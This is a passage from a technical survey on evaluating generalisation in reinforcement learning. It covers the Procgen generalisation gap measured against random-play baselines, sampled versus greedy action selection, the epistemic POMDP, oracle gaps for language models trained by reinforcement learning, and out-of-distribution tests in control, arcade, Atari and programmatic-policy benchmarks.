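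Suppose two agents, each in a different game, both average 9 points in training and 7 in testing, so both have a generalisation gap of 2 points. Random play averages 5 points in the first game and 0 in the second. The first agent's advantage over random play falls from 4 points in training to 2 in testing, so it keeps 50% of its advantage. The second agent's advantage falls from 9 points to 7, so it keeps 78%.

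If $b_{\text{train}}$ and $b_{\text{test}}$ are the random player's average returns on the two sets, the share that an agent keeps is

$$\frac{J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}) - b_{\text{test}}}{J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - b_{\text{train}}}$$

Three of Keshari's games are similar to the invented example. Their gaps are almost identical, but the share of the above-chance score that agents keep on new levels ranges from about three quarters to none.

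| Game | Random play, training | Agent, training | Random play, test | Agent, test | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.24 | 7.48 | 1.17 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 76% |
| BigFish | 0.90 | 4.40 | 0.84 | 2.82 | 1.58 | 57% |
| Heist | 3.54 | 4.42 | 3.15 | 2.88 | 1.54 | None |

The BigFish figure is uncertain because the six runs varied so much that the agents' scores were not significantly above the floor after Keshari corrected for testing eight games. In Heist, even the advantage on training levels was not statistically significant.

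Keshari also trained agents in three games for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. In Heist, the training score rose to 6.94, well above chance, while the test score was 3.00, still no better than random play. In FruitBot, the agents averaged 26.88 in training and 20.96 in testing. FruitBot's gap of 5.92 is larger than Heist's 3.94, but random play in FruitBot scores below zero, and in testing the agents kept 81% of their training advantage over random play.

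Random play is a weak baseline, so beating it shows that an agent does better than chance but not that it is competent. The blank-screen agents behind Procgen's normalisation constants usually score higher than random play, because they can learn habits such as always running right. Measured against those constants, Keshari's agents, trained for 8 million steps, scored close to zero on new levels in CoinRun, BigFish, BossFight and Dodgeball.

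### Differences in difficulty

In an i.i.d. split, the two sets of tasks are equally hard on average, but a particular draw of 200 training levels may be easier or harder than the test levels. The random player offers a rough check, since it learns nothing from the training levels. In Heist it scored 0.39 points higher on the training levels than on the test levels. This difference has a standard error of about 0.34 and may be noise, but it is about a quarter of the agents' gap of 1.54. The check is only rough because random play seldom reaches the parts of a level that demand skill.

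The choice of test levels can also change a comparison between methods. Unless the experimenter fixes a seed, Procgen picks a different set of held-out levels at each evaluation. Keshari compared two network designs on Heist, testing the same trained agents on three different sets. The p-value for the difference in test returns ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference could be called significant depended on which set was used.

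### Two ways to choose an action

At test time, a PPO agent can either sample an action from its policy or always take the most probable one (greedy selection). The two methods behave nearly the same when one action has almost all the probability. Otherwise the same network can score very differently under each, as seen in the returns on held-out levels.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
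|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the sampled policy scored five times as much as random play, but the greedy version of the same policy scored less than random play in all six runs. In FruitBot, the greedy version scored higher than the sampled one, so no single correction converts between sampled and greedy scores.

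Greedy selection also reduced the gap, from 1.55 to 0.61 in Miner and from 1.54 to 0.71 in Heist, but the agents had become worse than a random player. The smaller gap therefore did not show that they generalised better.

Selecting actions by different methods on the training and test sets would break the fourth premise. Miner's sampled training score minus its greedy test score is 6.88, more than four times the gap when actions are sampled on both sets. Keshari audited the released code of twelve Procgen projects and found none that mixed methods. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-style agents. In nine, the evaluation code doesn't explicitly choose a method, so sampling is a default that readers may not know about. Six report a running average collected during training, which covers several versions of the network instead of one finished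 agent.

A greedy agent may do worse than chance because it gets stuck. If "left" is slightly more probable than "up" in front of a wall, the agent pushes against the wall until time runs out, while a random player eventually moves on. It may also do worse because several buttons do the same thing and split the probability between them, so the agent picks a move with a lower total probability. Keshari tested this second explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable move. Scores did not improve in Miner, Heist or CoinRun, which fits the first explanation but does not prove it.

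### Undecided policies and duplicate buttons

The spread of a policy's probabilities is its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

A policy's entropy is 0 when it always takes the same action, and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ when it gives all 15 Procgen actions equal probability. High entropy at the end of training, called residual entropy, might suggest that the agent never settled on a way to play. If so, measuring it would be a quick way to check whether a generalisation gap is worth interpreting.

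The check gives too many false alarms. With a threshold of 2.0, which Keshari chose for the test, it flags six of the eight games. In four of those six, the sampled policies scored clearly above the random floor on new levels. The Miner policy scored well even though its entropy was 2.09, or 77% of the maximum.

Between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy came from buttons that do the same thing. Keshari identified these duplicates by copying a game at a given moment, trying all 15 actions from that position and comparing the results. The games had only 4 to 11 distinct actions. In Miner, three buttons move the character left and three move it right. An agent that is certain it should go left but chooses evenly among the three buttons has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Merging the duplicates reduced Miner's entropy from 2.08 to 0.72.

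These results come from one algorithm and mostly from undertrained agents, whose policies may be less deterministic than those of stronger agents. The Heist result is harder to dismiss, because the agents trained for 25 million steps had learned their training levels and still did no better than chance on new ones.

### Failures that return does not identify

Return combines every term in the reward function, so equal losses of return can come from different failures. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents in a platform game and changed only the game's appearance at test time. The agent gains reward for covering new ground and loses it for jumping, standing still and taking time.

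Replacing one background image with another lowered the return by 170 points and the success rate by 10%. Changing the colour of the layout from cyan to red lowered the return by a similar 161 points, but the success rate fell by 63%. After the colour change, the agents could still move through the level and covered 96% as much distance as before. But success requires covering 490 units of a course of about 500, so a small shortfall counts as failure.

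Success rates can also mislead. A policy that held down "right" and "jump" throughout succeeded in 59% of episodes, but its return was about −5,000. Trained agents averaged a few hundred below zero on the version of the game they were trained on. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore report distance, progress and success alongside return.

### Why the best training policy can do badly on new tasks

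Even a carefully measured gap does not reveal its cause. A natural explanation is that the network misreads unfamiliar levels, as the robot zookeeper misread new maps. Ghosh and colleagues argue that there is a further cause, which lies in the objective of training. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent trains on a finite number of tasks. Many possible worlds are consistent with what happened there. They agree about the training tasks and disagree about the rest.
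2. Given the training evidence $D$, each candidate world $M$ has some probability $P(M \mid D)$. A candidate is a complete contextual MDP, which specifies how every task works, including those the agent has never seen.
3. At test time, one candidate is the real world, but the agent does not know which. Its full situation is the pair $(M, s)$, and it observes only the state $s$.
4. The agent therefore faces a partially observable problem, even if the screen shows the whole state of the game. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge. A hidden payload, by contrast, is missing from the agent's input.
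5. If the probabilities are right, a policy's expected test return is its average return over the candidates:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

6. In a fully observed MDP, there is always a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, and standard training looks for such a policy. In a partially observable problem, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory generally has to choose at random in some states.

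The clothing-picture game, with its one-point penalty for each wrong guess, makes the cost concrete. An episode lasts at most 20 guesses. Suppose the training evidence leaves an 80% chance that a new picture is a shirt and a 20% chance that it is a coat. There are three ways to play:

- Always answer "shirt". This loses 20 points one time in five, for an average of −4.
- Answer "shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong. The average is −0.2, the best possible.
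- Choose at random on every guess, without remembering earlier ones. The best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives two thirds for "shirt" and one third for "coat". The average is −0.8.

On a training picture, where the agent knows the label, all three approaches guess correctly the first time and score 0. So the same knowledge of clothing can produce a gap of 4, 0.2 or 0.8, depending on what the agent does when it is wrong. In ordinary image classification, the classifier gets only one guess, so choosing the most likely label is optimal.

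A policy can be optimal in nearly every candidate world and still do worse on average than random play. Suppose an action called "switch" earns 1 point per step in 99% of candidate worlds and loses 199 points per step in the other 1%, while "stay" always earns nothing. Always switching is the best policy in 99% of the worlds, but averaged over all of them it loses 1 point per step. Choosing between the two actions at random loses half as much. This constructed example uses an extreme penalty and doesn't show what usually happens.

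Adding randomness everywhere does not always help. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching path with the goal at either the far left or the far right end. A good policy without memory picks a side at random and keeps to it. With ten levels of branching, it reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later branches, its success rate falls to about 19%. The agent should be random only where it is uncertain. This may help explain why sampling did better than greedy selection in Miner and worse in FruitBot, although nobody has tested that connection.

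For algorithm design, the argument implies that training should prepare an agent for its own mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm called LEEP to do this:

1. It draws four overlapping random subsets of the training levels and trains one policy on each. The subsets stand in for different candidate worlds.
2. It penalises each policy for departing from a combined policy, so that the four do not drift apart without reason.
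3. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Where the four agree, the agent acts decisively. Where they disagree, it keeps several options open.

After training on 200 easy levels in four Procgen games known for large gaps, LEEP achieved higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched PPO in BigFish. Its gap was smaller in all four games. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, and LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the benefit did not come only from having several networks. However, four subsets of the training levels only crudely approximate the full range of environments consistent with the training data.

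The conflict between training and test objectives shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, because more tasks rule out more candidates. It disappears if one policy is best in all the remaining candidates. This is consistent with the CoinRun gap closing at around 16,000 levels.

The same reasoning applies to language models that solve problems by writing out steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, consider a problem with four equally likely answers. A policy that cannot react to feedback gets an average reward of at most 1/4, while one that rules out each failed answer and tries another gets 1. A model doing mathematics gets no reward signal at test time, so it has to judge its own attempts.

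### Training on the test set as a comparison

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, avoid differences in difficulty by scoring two models on the same test set. One model trains on the benchmark's training problems. The other, the oracle, trains directly on the test problems. If $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{oracle}}$ are their accuracies on the test set, the Oracle Performance Gap is

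$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

An OPG of 20% means that the normally trained model's accuracy is a fifth lower than the oracle's. Chen and colleagues measured the OPG for the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on four benchmarks of mathematical and medical questions. It ranged from −0.8% to 1.1% with reinforcement learning and from 4.7% to 36% with supervised training on worked solutions. They conclude that performance on unseen problems from the same benchmark is no longer a sufficient measure of generalisation for models trained by reinforcement learning.

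Successful generalisation would also produce a near-zero OPG, so the untrained model's score matters here, just as the random floor does in Procgen. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three of the eight comparisons.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained on training set | Oracle | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH (competition problems) | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| 3B, GSM8K (school word problems) | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 |
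| 7B, HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

On HeadQA, training on separate problems produced 98% of the oracle's 23-point improvement, which is good evidence of transfer within the benchmark. On GSM8K it produced only 81%, although the OPG was barely 1%, because the model already had most of the oracle's accuracy before training. On MATH, the oracle gained just five points and still failed on a quarter of the problems it had trained on. The OPG was close to zero partly because training on the test problems helped so little. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that a model already finds some of the time, so it may have little to strengthen on problems the model never solves.

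The supervised comparison is less clear than its large OPG suggests, because the 7B supervised oracle reached 64.2% on MATH, below the model's accuracy before training.

A model may also have seen the test problems before reinforcement learning began. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of the text of problems from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 21% of cases, a version specialised in mathematics in 55%, and Llama3.1-8B in 4%. On a newer benchmark, all three scored 0%. If a model has already seen the test problems, the normal model and the oracle both start with that advantage, and the difference between them shrinks.

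Chen and colleagues cite the improvement over the original models after training as evidence against leakage. This evidence is weak, because Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards raised the specialised model's accuracy on MATH-500. The OPG was also about 1% or less for Llama-3-8B, on mathematical and other benchmarks, which is stronger evidence. Leakage may explain part of the result in Qwen models, but probably not all of it.

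Three stress tests then looked for weaknesses that the standard split had missed:

- Difficulty. The team trained separate models on each of five difficulty levels. On a balanced test set, the 3B model trained on the easiest problems solved 32.5% of the hardest ones, compared with 47.5% for the model trained on the hardest. For the 7B model the difference was only 2.5 points, the smallest step in the reported scores.
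- Distance. The team trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of increasingly different ones. The 7B model gained 7.25 points over the original on the nearest set and lost 2.5 on the farthest. Each set had 80 problems, so the final loss amounts to two problems, but the 3B model followed the same downward trend.
- Changed rules. The team rewrote problems to include a false rule, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on the ordinary problems to 41.2%, often because it applied the normal rule anyway.

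Chen and colleagues give no score for the original models on the rewritten problems, so the last test does not show that reinforcement learning caused the failure. But the drop is large enough to show that a near-zero OPG does not guarantee flexible reasoning. The standard split tests new problems of a familiar kind, and a model can do well on those but fail when the rules change.

### Test return first, gap second

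The gap doesn't measure the return an agent earns on new tasks, which is what people train it for, and a method can narrow the gap simply by learning less. Suppose one method scores 9 in training and 7 in testing, while another scores 5 and 4.5 in the same game. The second has the smaller gap, but the first is better on new tasks.

Keshari compared two networks on Heist after 25 million steps. One had a gap 1.06 points smaller than the other, a statistically significant difference. Over a third of that difference came from its lower training score, and neither network was clearly above chance on new levels. Ranking by gap would therefore favour one network even though neither had demonstrated any transfer.

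A small generalisation gap is of little use unless the test return is good enough. Judging that requires knowing a random agent's score on the same levels, how the tested agent chose its actions and preferably the score of a stronger baseline, such as an agent that sees only a blank screen. A small gap does make an agent predictable, because its training score is a good guide to its later performance. That is an argument for giving the gap more weight, since benchmark games differ from the tasks people eventually care about.

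The gap and the training score together help to diagnose a weak test score. After 25 million steps on Heist, agents scored well on the training levels but at chance on the test levels. This suggests that what they learned did not transfer, and that remedies such as more varied levels or regularisation might help. After 8 million steps on CoinRun, agents had mediocre scores on both sets and almost no gap. They had not yet learned to play their training levels, so the thing to improve was the training itself.

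## Test tasks outside the training range

An i.i.d. split says little about tasks that the training generator cannot produce. To test an agent on such tasks, the experimenter chooses two distributions over contexts, $p_{\text{train}}(c)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(c)$, and draws the training tasks from one and the test tasks from the other. The split is out-of-distribution if the two distributions differ. Most of the experiments below meet a stronger condition:

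$$p_{\text{train}}(c) = 0 \quad \text{wherever} \quad p_{\text{test}}(c) > 0$$

Test tasks outside the training range could not have come up in training, however many training tasks the experimenter drew. An example is testing the platform-game agent on gaps wider than any in training.

### What a seed cannot control

To build a split like this, the experimenter needs a factor to set, such as gap width. Training on low seeds and testing on high ones is still an i.i.d. split, because a seed is only a label and a higher seed does not produce wider gaps.

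Kirk and colleagues argue that a generator controlled only by a seed leaves the experimenter one meaningful choice, the number of training levels. The experimenter can train on one level, a limited set, or everything except a few held-out seeds. The test set is always the full distribution or a sample of it. An experimenter could measure thousands of generated levels and hold out those with the widest gaps, but this takes a lot of work and cannot produce a gap wider than the generator makes.

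Procgen has an easy and a hard setting, but they are coarse. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, point out that easy levels vary greatly in difficulty and some are harder than some hard levels. They rewrote the 16 games to expose more than 200 parameters, including the number of sections in a level and the character's jumping ability. They did not propose a standard test, so studies that choose different settings will be hard to compare.

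The best argument for generators is that they produce more diverse tasks than any list of factors set by hand. Five factors with ten settings each give 100,000 tasks, whereas the arcade-game generators in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) can make about $10^8$ levels per game at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty. A hand-set list also includes only the differences that somebody thought of.

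Kirk and colleagues accept much of this. They think generation is often the only good way to get a wide variety of layouts, and they recommend combining it with factors the experimenter controls. In the platform game, the experimenter would set the gap width and let the seed determine everything else. Testing 1,000 seeds at each width would show the effect of width, averaged over many layouts. *Kinetix* (2024), a benchmark of physics-based control tasks, instead combines a random generator built for maximum variety with 74 hand-designed levels.

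### Friction and gravity

With two controllable factors, there are several ways for a test task to be new. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, the factors are friction and the strength of gravity. In some training tasks, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Test tasks fall into three groups:

- Interpolation. The task lies within the training set, such as friction 0.7 with gravity 1. That exact value may never have come up, but values on both sides of it did.
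- Combinatorial interpolation. Each value occurred in training, but never with the other. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is an example.
- Extrapolation. At least one value lies outside its training range, such as friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5.

Suppose the agent controls a vehicle that has to slide to a stop before it reaches a wall, and that it can read the friction $f$ and gravity $g$. From a given speed, the stopping distance on level ground is proportional to $1/(f g)$. But the agent might have learned the rule $1/\min(f, g)$, which uses only the smaller number. The two rules always agree in training, because one number is always 1 and the other is never larger. The table gives stopping distances as multiples of the distance at $f = g = 1$.

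| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test | True distance | Distance under the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Combinatorial interpolation | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation | 0.61 | 0.91 |

An agent with the wrong rule would pass every interpolation test. With the friction and gravity factors both at 0.5, it would brake at half the necessary distance and hit the wall. At friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5, it would only stop early. Training on a few tasks in which both factors varied together would correct the rule, but more training on the original tasks would not.

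The two combinatorial tests also differ in severity. With both factors at 0.8, the stopping distance is within the training range of 1 to 2. With both at 0.5, it is 4, far outside that range, even though the agent met each value separately in training. Kirk and colleagues' formal definition would separate these cases, because it limits combinatorial interpolation to the convex hull of the training tasks, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle that includes (0.8, 0.8) but not (0.5, 0.5). Kirk and colleagues nevertheless call (0.5, 0.5) combinatorial interpolation in their worked example, and this section follows that looser usage.

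An average over a wide test range can mix results from tasks inside and outside the training range. Suppose training covers every combination of two factors between 0.75 and 1.25, and the test tasks are spread evenly over all combinations between 0.5 and 1.5. A quarter of the test tasks then fall inside the training range.

### Why extrapolation needs an assumption

Suppose the agent trains only with gravity at 1 and friction $f$ between 0.5 and 1. One possible rule is that the stopping distance is $1/f$ for every value of $f$. Another is that the distance is $1/f$ when $f$ is at least 0.5 and stays at 2 for lower friction. Both rules fit every training task, but at $f = 0.2$ they give distances of 5 and 2 respectively.

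Ghosh and colleagues argue that more training tasks rule out more candidate worlds. But no number of tasks with friction between 0.5 and 1 can rule out a candidate that differs only below 0.5. Something other than the training data has to favour one candidate over the other, such as an engineer's knowledge of the physics, a network whose structure favours the right kind of formula, or experience from related problems. An agent may also be able to work out from its first slide that the floor is slippery, but it still needs a suitable response.

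Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard method to behave correctly when a factor takes a value not seen in training. They expect the most difficulty with factors that have no natural order, such as the type of enemy. An agent trained against slow and fast enemies has some basis for handling a faster one, but much less for handling one that shoots.

### Six control problems with adjustable physics

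*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) was an early systematic comparison of interpolation and extrapolation. It used six standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), pushing a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and moving a two-legged and a one-legged robot forward (HalfCheetah and Hopper). Each problem had two or three adjustable physical parameters, which the agent could not observe.

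Every problem came in three versions. The default version used fixed standard values. The random version drew new values for each episode from a range around the standard ones, and the extreme version drew them from the ranges on either side. These were the values for HalfCheetah:

| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
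| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the extreme version, all the parameters were outside the random version's ranges at once. The random version covered every combination of parameter values within its ranges, so the study did not test combinatorial interpolation.

The team measured the percentage of successful episodes instead of return, because a heavier robot uses more energy and so changes the reward. For the two walking robots, success meant covering 20 metres. Agents trained for 15,000 episodes, and each test had 1,000. The interpolation score came from training and testing on the random version, which amounts to an i.i.d. split with an unlimited supply of tasks. The extrapolation score combined three success rates:

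$$\text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{S_{DR} \times S_{DE} \times S_{RE}}$$

The first letter in each subscript stands for the training version and the second for the test version, so $S_{DE}$ is the success rate of agents trained on the default version and tested on the extreme one. Because the score is a geometric mean, it is zero if any of the three success rates is zero.

The study compared two plain algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two schemes designed for generalisation, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt trains on all episodes at first, then only on the worst 10%. RL² uses a recurrent network whose memory lasts for two episodes of the same task, so that it can infer the hidden parameters. The other methods used a simple feed-forward network. The team scored RL² on the second episode, so it had a practice episode that the other methods did not need. The table gives averages over the six problems.

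| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the plain algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised ones. EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO on both measures and had the best interpolation score. The other three specialised combinations did badly even on the default version, so their low extrapolation scores mostly reflect failed training.

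A2C's lead in extrapolation also depends on one problem, Pendulum. Plain PPO never succeeded on the default version of Pendulum, so its extrapolation score there is zero. Over the other five problems, the scores average 58% for A2C, 58% for PPO and 60% for EPOpt with PPO, too close to rank them.

Extrapolation was usually harder than interpolation. PPO's success rate fell from 95% to 39% in HalfCheetah and from 40% to 10% in Hopper, but it rose from 84% to 90% in MountainCar. Many of the extreme MountainCar settings gave the car a much stronger push, which made the hill easy to climb. Tasks outside the training range are not necessarily harder, so evaluators need to check how difficult the test tasks are when an agent gets a good extrapolation score.

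### Generated levels and human-made levels

Differences between game levels are harder to list than physical constants. Justesen and colleagues wrote level generators for four arcade games, each with a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. Higher settings added enemies or things to collect, made the layout more complex and, in two of the games, enlarged the playable area. They trained A2C agents either at a fixed difficulty or with a difficulty that rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. They then tested the agents on generated levels and on five human-designed levels per game.

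Scores can be hard to compare across difficulty levels. In Zelda, a game of mazes, keys and enemies, agents trained for 60 million steps at difficulty 0.5 averaged 3.45 points on new levels of that difficulty and 4.00 at difficulty 1. The average rose because the harder levels offered more points, while the agents' share of the maximum fell from 78% to 58%.

Training on harder levels did not automatically prepare agents for easier ones. Agents trained for the same time at difficulty 1 averaged 3.56 points at that difficulty but only 0.27 at difficulty 0.5, less than the 0.38 of an agent acting at random. After 100 million steps, the score at difficulty 0.5 had risen to 3.05.

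The next table shows the better of the two training methods for each game, tested at difficulty 1 and on the human-made levels.

| Game | Training difficulty | Generated levels, share of maximum | Human-made levels, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Fixed at 1 | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | Adjusted to the agent | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | Fixed at 1 | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | Adjusted to the agent | 57% | 0% |

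In Solarfox, the agent did about equally well on the generated and human-made levels, although this result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents won 57% of the generated levels and none of the human-made ones.

To look for an explanation, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels per game and used a statistical method to plot the generated and human-made levels by similarity. All the human-made Boulderdash levels were far from the generated ones, while those in Solarfox fell within the generated clusters, which matches the agents' scores on the two games. In Frogs, one human-made level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four were close to a cluster of generated levels, and the team could not explain why the agents failed on those too. Testing on human-made levels can reveal a weakness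 that would be missed by varying only a list of known factors, but it does not show what causes the weakness.

### Atari game modes

Many Atari cartridges came with several versions of a game, called modes, which designers made decades ago to entertain people. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, recommended these modes as tests because no AI researcher had chosen them to suit an algorithm. They trained DQN on the default mode of each of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other modes without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on each test mode for the same number of frames. The last column gives the score from repeating the single best action throughout.

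| Game and mode | What changes | Trained on the default mode | Trained on the test mode | One repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 4 | Some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, mode 1 | Buses appear, and traffic is heavier and faster | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Hero, mode 1 | The game starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | Bricks are invisible until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
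| Space Invaders, mode 1 | The shields move | 259 | 754 | 193 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and going up while avoiding cars is a good policy in every mode. DQN trained on the default mode scored 31.4 there but almost nothing on mode 1, where repeating a single action earned 5 points. Early in training, its score on mode 1 also improved, but it later fell as the agent adapted too closely to the default traffic. Mode 1 changes the look, number and speed of the vehicles together, so the test does not show which change caused the failure.

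Farebrother and colleagues then regularised the agents with dropout and a penalty on large weights. The zero-shot score on Freeway's mode 1 rose from 0.2 to 5.8, higher than the score of agents trained on mode 1 itself, which rarely found a reward. In Breakout, the zero-shot score fell from 43.4 to 31.0. Regularisation made a much larger difference once the agents trained further on the new mode. In Hero, regularised agents scored 117 on mode 1 without further training, and unregularised agents scored 82. After 50 million frames of training on that mode, they scored 4,105 and 497, a gap that was hard to predict from the zero-shot scores.

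### Programs against neural networks

A programmatic policy is a short program in a small purpose-built language, with rules such as "if there is a marker here, pick it up and move on". A search algorithm looks for a program that earns a high return. Several groups had reported that these policies extrapolate better than neural networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined this claim on three benchmarks in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, and found that much of the programs' advantage came from differences between the experiments other than the type of policy.

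In the racing simulator TORCS, the programs had completed laps on unfamiliar tracks where neural networks crashed. But the networks also drove faster on their training tracks, and a car that never has to slow down in training is likely to leave the road at a sharper bend. At each step, the reward was

$$\beta V \cos\theta - |V \sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$. Rajabpour and colleagues reduced it to 0.5, which makes speed along the track worth less relative to the penalties for drifting off line. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, with the number of trained networks that completed each test track.

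| Track | Program | Network, $\beta = 1$ | Network, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (test) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road (test) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (test) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen (test) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The networks recovered most of the programs' advantage, but these counts include only networks that had learned to complete their training track: 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Of all training runs, between 27% and 33% succeeded, depending on the test track. The results for the programs and the original networks come from only three models each, which is weak evidence, especially since the simulator gives varying results even with a fixed random seed, according to *Imitation-Projected Programmatic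 Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

Karel is a grid world in which a simulated robot does small jobs, such as climbing stairs or escaping from a maze. Policies are trained on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and tested on a grid of 100 by 100. In the original comparison, policies written as programs could check only a few facts about the robot's surroundings, such as whether the cell ahead was clear, while one of the neural networks received the whole grid. That network always solved the small stairs and maze tasks but never solved the large ones.

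Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small feed-forward network the same local facts as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action is needed to distinguish going up a staircase from going down it, because the surroundings look the same. The network got the full score of 1.00 on four of the five tasks, on both small and large grids, while the programs did so on only two. On the fifth task, Harvester, the network scored 0.59 on small grids and 0.04 on large ones, and the programs scored 0.45 and zero.

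The local view helps because it keeps most of the robot's observations similar to those in training, even when the grid size is far outside the training range. A corridor looks the same from inside whether the maze is small or large, so a robot that follows the wall can keep doing so. But a local view was not enough by itself. An earlier recurrent network that had one failed on most of the large grids and often on the small ones too.

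The networks recovered least in Parking, where a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The distance between the parked cars is 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Neural policies succeeded in 86% of training attempts and 18% of test attempts, while the programs succeeded in 26% of training attempts and 16% of test attempts. The programs' generalisation gap is far smaller mainly because they did so badly in training.

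Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 of their test cases, while none of the 15 neural policies did. Rajabpour and colleagues take this as a sign that programs generalise better here. The evidence is weak, because even if neural policies had the same success rate of one in 15, a batch of 15 would contain no successful policy about 36% of the time.

The team also proposed a harder maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works. A language model wrote a program that solved it at every size, while a recurrent network solved about one maze in ten even at the training size. This comparison has a problem similar to the one the team had found in Karel, because the program read the positions of all the walls and the goal, although the team had described a task in which the agent senses only nearby cells.

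### Making a fair comparison

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the work, gives two conditions for a type of policy to generalise beyond its training range. Some policy of that type must solve the new tasks, and the training method must be able to find it. A failed test does not show which condition was unmet. In TORCS, the same kind of network crashed when trained with one reward and finished when trained with another, so that kind of network could represent a suitable policy.

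A comparison of two policy types should therefore give both the same observations and training reward, or test each type with every choice of observations and reward. The Karel experiments lack a program that can read the whole grid. The TORCS experiments lack a program trained to drive as fast as the original networks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that such a program would crash too, but they did not test this.

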